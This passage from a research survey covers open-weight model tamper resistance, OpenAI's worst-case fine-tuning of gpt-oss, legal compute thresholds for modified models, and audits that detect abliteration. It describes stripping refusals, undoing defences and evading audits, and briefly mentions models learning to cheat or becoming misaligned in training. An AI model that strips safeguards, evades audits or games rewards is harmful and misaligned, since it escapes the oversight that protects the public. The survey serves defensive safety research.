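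The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, while the defender's multiplier M shrinks to its k-th root. If training works normally once no singular value is above 100, the attacker needs k = 3 when M is a million and k = 6 when M is a trillion. Squaring M only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

The experiments support this. When SpecDef treated a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, three extra layers were enough to undo it, even at an α of one billion. Attacking a model with every layer treated takes more memory and compute, because moderate values in many layers multiply. For SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, undoing SpecDef at α = 100,000 took about 4 times as many weights as the treated model had, and 10 times as many at α = 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

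These figures are an upper bound on the attacker's costs, since the theorem gives a sufficient number of layers. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef does not hide its added layers, so someone who recognises them can cancel the change more cheaply. A tenfold increase is also a small obstacle when the original attack costs a few dollars.

### How far the theorem reaches

Rosati and colleagues think the theorem applies to every method that works by slowing convergence. After ruling out distance and bad local minima as ways to slow it, they prove that only the weight matrices can raise a network's curvature without limit, because the data and the activation functions can contribute only a fixed amount. Any defence that makes training arbitrarily slow must therefore inflate the weight matrices, and by the theorem an attacker can bring them down again with little effort.

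The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs have a maximum size, as word representations in a language model do.
- The activation functions don't magnify changes, and neither do their first and second derivatives. This is roughly true of the common ones.
- The network is a plain chain of layers. The extension to attention and normalisation needs further technical conditions.

These seem reasonable for current models, and the paper expects exceptions only among very unusual designs. The step that rules out distance and bad local minima is weaker, because it relies on earlier experience and theory rather than a proof that no defence could use them. The theorem covers only arbitrarily large slowdowns, so a defence that slowed training by a fixed factor of, say, five without changing the weight matrices would be consistent with it.

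The theorem also doesn't cover obstacles other than curvature, such as a lack of data. Adding layers doesn't give an attacker the data needed to teach a filtered model about pathogens.

### Safety and security

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers are. The safety regime covers cases such as a company accidentally weakening a model's refusals while fine-tuning it, or a model learning to cheat because its training happens to reward cheating.

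In the safety regime, a verdict could state that anyone who fine-tunes the released model with standard optimisers, at learning rates within a tested range, will get a visibly broken model before a harmful one. The Llama results at α = 1,000,000 support this claim for the settings tested but do not guarantee it. Honest users would also have good reason to choose a different model that they can adapt.

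In the security regime, the verdict could give only the added cost of the attack. Rosati and colleagues conclude that even a large training bill would deter only people with little skill or money and would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

### Later work on curvature

The February paper suggested that future defences could obstruct training on particular data by aligning that data with particular singular values. Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues followed it in July 2026 with *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. The title indicates that the control is meant to act on one kind of data and that the guarantees hold with only a limited number of examples.

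In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance*, published in October, Rosati and colleagues describe the guarantees in both papers as holding "under specified attack assumptions". Such a guarantee can be correct and still not cover an attacker who restructures the network first. The useful advance for a developer would be a model that a hospital can fine-tune but that still resists training on weapons data.

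Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combine steep curvature with plateaus, where the loss is nearly flat and the gradient is too close to zero to give training much direction. They also estimate the Hessian with less computation, because the amount required had kept earlier methods of this type from working on large models. They report that the model strongly resists harmful fine-tuning, even by attackers who vary their training settings, and largely keeps its ability to learn other tasks.

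According to the February paper, plateaus allow larger learning rates, and defences that only flatten the loss are even easier to defeat than SpecDef. Nguyen and colleagues combine both approaches, so this may not fully apply to their method.

### Locks built into the architecture

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, give another reason to doubt defences based on curvature. Known ways to rewrite a network without changing its outputs follow simple patterns, which an informed attacker can recognise and reverse with negligible effort. A defender could search for less obvious weights by optimisation, but that means using gradient descent to find weights from which gradient descent works badly. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small digit-reading network, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run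 found weights that kept the network's outputs and had much higher curvature, although such weights exist.

Their alternative, DLR-Lock, makes each update take more memory or computation. A computer running a model can discard each layer's activations as soon as it has used them, but training has to store or recalculate them to work out the gradient. DLR-Lock replaces the part of each layer that processes words separately with a chain of about 140 narrow layers that has roughly the same number of weights and imitates the original. A longer chain produces more activations for training to store or recalculate.

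They define the strength of a lock as a factor κ. For every task and every level of performance p,

cost of reaching p from the locked model ≥ κ × cost of reaching p from the original

The cost is in processor hours and includes any search for good training settings, so this is a budget in compute instead of updates.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated κ is at least 6.4 when the target is the best result the locked model could reach on ordinary text. The locked model needed 4.8 times as much training text, and recalculating activations added a third to the computation needed to process it. Only the extra third follows directly from the architecture. The 4.8 comes from a sweep over four learning rates, so a better training recipe might reduce it.

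Locking lowered the model's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8%. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the longest chain made reading a 32,000-token prompt 1.22 times slower and a 1,000-token prompt 2.35 times slower. The lock slows all fine-tuning, harmless or harmful, but has no obvious effect on abliteration, which doesn't need gradients.

An attacker can also convert the chains back into ordinary layers. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much compute as locking the model did, and works best with text similar to the developer's own training data. But only one person has to do this, since they can then share the unlocked model.

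*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a narrower defense, an added layer meant to stop harmful examples from producing any gradient. In its tests, the layer could still tell harmful examples from safe ones after harmless fine-tuning. The protection fails once some harmful examples get past the layer, and an attacker who has the weights can keep rewording examples until some do.

### Encryption and keys

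Since their theorem rules out security through slower convergence, Rosati and colleagues suggest two methods from ordinary computer security. One is hardware attestation, in which a chip proves which software it is running. The other is functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one particular result from encrypted data and learn nothing else about the data.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) gives a working example on a smaller scale. Its method ties a network's accuracy to a secret key, and authorised users adapt the network by updating only the key. In its tests, this worked as well as unrestricted fine-tuning, while accuracy without the key fell nearly to chance. It leaves large language models to future work.

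A key can protect a stolen model, but it doesn't suit an open-weight release, because giving everyone the key removes the protection and a model whose key is withheld is hardly open. The limit theorem doesn't apply while the key stays secret, since an attacker without it has no working network to train. Tse and colleagues describe a version in which the graphics processor manages the keys, so that running or modifying the model requires an authorised decryption step. They consider the idea promising but note that nobody has yet demonstrated it on a frontier-size model.

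## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The defences in the last few sections try to keep a model's descendants safe. A developer can instead assume that its safeguards will fail, build the most dangerous descendant it can, and ask whether it would be acceptable for everyone to have it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025.

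OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning. The method assumes from the start that the model's refusals won't hold, and tests only how much dangerous help a fine-tuned version can give.

### The imagined attacker

The attacker in this test has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

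That last assumption depends less on the cost of computing than on the data, expertise and failed experiments needed before a successful training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

The budget does not cover actors with more resources. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights for others to build on. The company need not intend any harm.

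### How OpenAI fine-tuned the model

The researchers first used a short stage of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science.

The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to answer specialist questions with a web browser, and gave it extra training in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill where it was furthest behind human experts. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. This version had a terminal and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

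All of the fine-tuning started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b. Applying the results to the released weights therefore relies on the usual assumption that nearby checkpoints behave alike, and the researchers say the two have similar capabilities. They did not test the smaller gpt-oss-20b, reasoning that the larger model is more capable.

### What the fine-tuned models could do

The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on four biology tests.

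| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss against experts | gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus answer) | Below | One point above |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

On the first test, the released model scores zero because it refuses every question. After fine-tuning, it scores above expert level, so a refusal rate is a poor measure of what a model knows.

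The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. In the model card, which reports on the release version, o3 also comes first on that test.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 (a Chinese open-weight model) with a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models broke into any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

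Wallace and colleagues give several reasons. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not make it more capable. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon. Other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

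Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine, but would probably reveal an intruder on a live system.

### From the results to the release

The first of OpenAI's two questions was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the level that OpenAI's policy on severe risks calls High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned model that mostly trailed o3 was probably below High too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area.

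The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. This is close to the relative-cost definition of a reachable set, with public models as the baseline. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. The exception was troubleshooting unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before fine-tuning. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

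The comparison was uneven, because they did not fine-tune the other open models. Let a be the measured score of the fine-tuned gpt-oss and b the best score among the others. Testers never bring out everything a model can do, so let x and y be the ability they missed in each. Then

true lead of gpt-oss = (a + x) − (b + y)

If a is 40, b is 38, x is 2 and y is 5, gpt-oss appears to lead by 2 points but actually trails by 1. The other models had much less preparation, so y is probably larger than x, and the measured lead probably overstates the real one. Wallace and colleagues make the same argument. It seems right, but it would fail if gpt-oss responded unusually well to some method they didn't try.

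### A baseline that moves

The answer to the second question changed during the study. At first, the researchers' main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI reports that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Releasing gpt-oss therefore added less to what was already available, even though its weights were as dangerous as before.

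This baseline is unlikely to fall, because nobody can recall published weights. Each release also raises it for the next. Meta compared its 32-billion-weight coding model, Code World Model, with three public models, including gpt-oss-120b. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the new model performed at or below their level and so added no new frontier risk. Like Tse and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn that such small steps can add up, and they recommend considering absolute risk alongside the comparison.

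The result also depends on the attacker's skill. Training gpt-oss on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3 was one of the methods that failed to make it better at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. An attacker with access to a model like that might write much better training examples for gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025. The same budget may therefore produce a more capable model now than it did in OpenAI's test.

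### A lower bound on the worst case

Let H(θ) be the dangerous capability of a model θ, R the set of models within the attacker's budget and S the few that the testers built. Since S is part of R,

largest H in S ≤ largest H in R

A verdict that every reachable model stays below a threshold T depends on the highest-scoring reachable model, but the test measures only the best model the testers produced. Suppose T is 50 and the testers' best model scores 42. The highest-scoring reachable model might score 43 or 70, so the verdict could be true or false. If the testers' best model scores 55, the verdict is false. This kind of test can therefore disprove the verdict but cannot prove it. OpenAI calls its own cybersecurity scores likely lower bounds on capability.

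A failed attack is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. OpenAI used its best reinforcement learning methods and the same training software that it uses for its own reasoning models, which few real attackers could match. On the other side, Wallace and colleagues list several gaps:

- The specialist datasets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills.
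- The models used simple tools, with no system for dividing work among several agents.
- Nobody tried further pre-training, for example on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

They had some reason to expect little from the third. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount. That suggests the filter removed little that an attacker would need to put back, and so gave little protection.

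The test covers only two kinds of misuse. OpenAI didn't try to raise the model's ability to do AI research, which it thought was far from High and unlikely to rise much with fine-tuning. The test also didn't cover whether further training could change the model's goals.

To check a verdict, outsiders also need to know T. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. The sixth asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. An outsider can therefore see roughly how capable the fine-tuned models were, but not how close they came to the High threshold. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says this changed none of its conclusions.

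### How well one attack predicts another

Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour, which seems to contradict the argument above. Both can be right, because fine-tuning may reveal more than any prompt could get from the original checkpoint and still reveal less than a better fine-tuning run would.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the first part in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tried 11 attacks on each of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a set made with eight methods for unlearning dangerous biology. Five attacks searched for prompts, and the other six tampered with the model by changing its activations, pruning it or fine-tuning it. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions for the undefended model and three of the defended ones.

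| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tested the circuit-breaking model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning recovered most of it, and none of these fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 updates. (TAR held up best, but that version of the model could barely write fluent text.)

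The better of two hostile fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt attack that the defences' developers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. So a short fine-tuning run usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, including prompts nobody has invented yet, but it isn't a proved upper bound, since it fell short of the private attack on five models.

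The results of mild tampering (pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text) correlated with the success of prompt attacks. Adding the tampering results to the prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

Predicting one hostile fine-tuning run from another is harder. Che and colleagues found that these attacks behaved differently from all the others and varied a lot among themselves. Developers of open-weight models need this prediction more than any other, because they use a pre-release test to estimate what a stranger's fine-tuning could do. All 65 models also came from one original, so the pattern may differ for models derived from another.

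### How often developers run such tests

Such tests were still rare when Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, and gpt-oss was the only frontier example they knew of. They also note that the field has no agreed list of attacks to include, so two developers could both report "worst-case" tests that cover very different attacks.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for open weights, since one expert can publish a modified copy for everyone else. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking task instead of doing it, possibly because of safety training, so its scores may understate what a modified copy could do. Meta plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future assessments.

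At least one developer has since followed OpenAI's example. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports internal tests, outside testing by four organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It treated the comparison with existing models as necessary but not sufficient, and also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

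Thinking Machines Lab changed the order of release for its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says that customers could at first fine-tune the model only through the company's own service, and that the weights would follow once outside safety testing was complete. If the tests find a serious problem, the company can still keep the weights private.

Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from the Chinese developer Z.AI, now call worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before open release. Government institutes have published less on particular releases. In its contribution to the study by Che and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute tested research models, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) covers the data filtering for protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested.

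## Legal thresholds and re-checking

OpenAI chose to attack its own model before releasing it, and Meta chose not to. AI laws have begun to specify who has to examine a modified model, and the main ones base this on how much computing power the modification used.

### The European one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, the company that develops it and places it on the European market) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

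The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. A modifier becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of this, the Commission uses

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

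Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. This fallback is usually stricter than using a third of the actual figure. If the original figure is 6 × 10²⁴, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴, but a modifier who didn't know that figure would have to use 3.3 × 10²², which is 60 times lower.

By contrast, the Commission treats any changes a provider makes to its own model after the main pre-training run begins as part of the same model, and the provider's duties continue throughout. A footnote adds that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, control over the weights may determine who counts as the modifier. The company could then be responsible for the result.

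The rule has barely changed since 2025. The European Commission repeats the one-third figure in its *General FAQ* and expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, and lists delays for high-risk AI systems but no change for modifiers. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

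The 10²⁵ threshold could still change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it to 10²⁶ would also raise the fallback threshold for modifiers tenfold.

### How far below the line the attacks fall

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on ten examples of 500 tokens each, for five epochs. That is 25,000 tokens, so the run takes

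6 × 7,000,000,000 × 25,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ operations

Training the same model from scratch on 2.4 trillion tokens would take about 10²³ operations, so the threshold for becoming a provider, a third of that, is about 3.3 × 10²². The attack that stripped Llama-2's refusals used about one 30-millionth as many operations as the threshold, so it would not make the attacker a provider.

If the modifier trains the whole model, the number of weights cancels out of the comparison, and the threshold becomes a third of the tokens the original developer used. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to attack models trained on 550 billion, about 0.06% as many. The threshold would have been 183 billion. Abliteration, merging and simple rounding use no training compute.

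Someone who retrains a model heavily can cross the legal threshold and become a provider. A third of the chip-hours OpenAI spent on gpt-oss-120b would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined. The biology start-up in METR's example might also become a provider.

Gomes calls the gap below the threshold a regulatory blind spot. This is right about safeguards, but the Commission had other purposes too. It reasons that a modification above the threshold has probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and changed the model enough that its users need new documentation. It also says the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the systemic risk. By the same reasoning, a provider probably can foresee that strangers will remove its model's refusals with ten examples, so that risk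 should stay in the provider's assessment.

Regulators also have practical reasons to prefer a compute threshold. Modifiers can calculate how much compute they will use before they start, without running dangerous tests. A rule covering every change that weakens refusal would apply to hospitals that fine-tune on harmless records and hobbyists who compress a model to fit on a laptop, and few of them could carry out a full safety evaluation. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and says it may change its approach.

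The guidelines also leave some room for smaller modifications to confer provider status, because compute is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model, including its systemic risk. Someone could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model does this. The FAQ weighs against that reading, since it ties provider status specifically to the one-third figure. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

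### California's derivatives

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have put more of the burden on the original developer. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

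For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, the European line would be 3.3 × 10²⁵, almost the same as SB 1047's. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat modifications below the line. In Europe, a smaller modification creates no new provider. Under SB 1047, it created a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer still had duties. Derivatives also included exact copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software.

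Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer's testing procedure had to assess the risks of modifications after training, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The bill also used a baseline, excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

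This was close to a legal duty to judge the reachable set, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations as the budget. But the definition of a fine-tuned derivative was flawed, because it covered copies made with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations only if "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out a 20-cent fine-tuning run, which cost too little to create either a derivative or a new covered model. A July 2024 summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) mentions no minimum cost for derivatives, so the condition may have been a late mistake. The separate duty to test for modifications had no minimum cost and would have covered some of the gap.

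An earlier draft of SB 1047 counted hazardous capabilities even if they appeared only after fine-tuning, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Another set the threshold relative to the original model's compute, apparently at a quarter of it, judging by the commentary in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, which does not make developers responsible for derivatives of their models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The compute total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. The largest developers must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, so the company chooses the threshold. Someone who removes the refusals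 from a downloaded model has no duties under the law.

### Tying the verdict to one file

A regulator could instead attach the verdict to one exact checkpoint and require a new check after every change. The checkpoint is easy to identify, because changing a single weight changes the file's cryptographic hash (a short string calculated from its contents). But the verdict would then lapse even after changes that make no practical difference.

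Rules and company policies therefore specify which changes require a new assessment. SB 1047 would have required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. The European Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

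Companies have tied their own triggers for reassessment to growth in ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these policies.

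Triggers like these work for detecting gains in capability, as they were written to do, but they would miss most of the changes that matter to a safety verdict. For instance, five updates on harmful examples add almost nothing to effective compute. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, some models became misaligned in the last quarter of a single fine-tuning run, well within any of these intervals. A developer worried about its model's goals would have to examine several checkpoints from each run.

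Re-checking also needs someone able and willing to do it. Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they release it, so Tse and colleagues want evaluations before an open release to set their warning thresholds at lower capability levels than for a closed model.

### Comparing a model with its base

A site that hosts modified models can check them without asking the modifier by comparing each upload with the original. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines two signals that an auditor can calculate from both sets of weights.

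The first is how strongly the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones along its refusal direction, divided by the same figure for the original. The ratio is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it. The second signal comes from the difference between the two sets of weights. Abliteration subtracts one direction from each matrix it edits, so nearly all of the change follows a single pattern. If the singular values of the change are 3, 1 and 1, the share that follows the strongest pattern is

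3² / (3² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 0.82

Most full fine-tuning spreads the change over many patterns, so it gives a lower share. Hurtado puts both signals on a common scale and adds them.

The study's registry has 273 checkpoints, but the main result comes from 94 of them, 57 abliterated and 37 with harmless changes. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen abliterated model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. The first signal alone had an AUROC of 0.84, and the second alone had 0.90. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the audit caught 90% of the abliterated models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

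Those rates are good enough for sorting models but not for banning them. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 modified models, of which 100 are abliterated. The audit would flag 90 of those and about 1,090 harmless ones, so only about one flagged model in 13 would be abliterated. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models instead of rejecting them.

Hurtado also describes two ways to defeat the audit. The easier one is to lie about the base model. If an uploader names an already abliterated model as the base, the difference between the two nearly disappears, and both models tested this way passed. Naming the wrong base by mistake does less harm, since the audit still caught an abliterated chat model when Hurtado compared it with the wrong clean relative.

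The other way is to train the model against the audit. Hurtado did this with a small Qwen model, which then passed on both signals but gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test requests. Its general-knowledge score fell from 0.59 to 0.58 and its mathematics score from 0.57 to 0.51. This result comes from a single model. None of six ordinary fine-tuning runs got past the weight signal, so evading it seems to require deliberate effort.

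TRACE looks for harmful fine-tuning instead, and doesn't need to run the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first fine-tuned copies of a trusted base model on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes for each kind of training, then combined the last two into one harmless reference. For an unknown model, TRACE finds the mixture of the harmful and harmless references that best matches its weight change:

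score = harmful share / (harmful share + harmless share)

If the best match uses 0.3 of the harmful reference and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score is 0.25. Bao and colleagues trained 760 test models with different proportions of harmful examples, and the score ranked them almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 in four model families. They also trained pairs of models on identical requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals. TRACE told these apart with an AUROC of 0.99, so it detects how a model learned to respond to harmful requests, not just that it was trained on them. The highest AUROC that any of five rival methods reached in any setting was 0.74.

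TRACE's score depends on the training data and measures behaviour only indirectly, although Bao and colleagues found that it rose with the success of attacks on the model. TRACE also needs at least four to eight reference runs of each kind for every base model. By default it uses only the query and value weights in attention, but abliteration usually edits the matrices that write each layer's output, so TRACE could miss it entirely. A host would need both audits. Even then, an attacker might make TRACE's score unreliable by rescaling the query weights, which would change them far more than the fine-tuning did.

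### Who carries the burden

| Rule | Who examines the modified model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU, modification below one third | No new provider | Removed safeguards |
| EU, modification above one third | The modifier | Few modifications are this large |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), below 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The original developer, in advance | The cost clause for cheap fine-tuning |
| SB 53 | The developer, for its own substantial changes | Changes by strangers |
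| Verdict on one exact checkpoint | Whoever changes it | Anonymous modifiers |
| Audit against a trusted base | The host | False bases and deliberate evasion |

Only the original developer can act before outsiders get the weights, and it usually has the most money and expertise. These are reasons to place a duty like SB 1047's on the developer for the most dangerous capabilities. The developer could try to meet that duty with a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

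For ordinary changes, the modifier knows the most about what happened to the model. Even above the one-third compute threshold, the European Commission limits the modifier's documentation to the change itself. The full duties apply only if the original model posed systemic risk. According to Gomes, companies that deploy modified models also face liability under the EU's revised rules on defective products, regardless of how much compute the modification used. This liability gives companies a reason to re-test, but does little about anonymous modifiers.

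The host sees every public upload, including anonymous ones, but the Commission counts the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores it. Checking uploads would also take a lot of computing, and would miss private copies, which never reach a host. Hurtado had to download each model in full and run it, and got through 71 of the 273 on one workstation.

An audit would also require the original developer to publish a signed hash of the base model, so that nobody could substitute another. Publishing the hash takes almost no effort, and it would also let users confirm that they are running the checkpoint the verdict describes.
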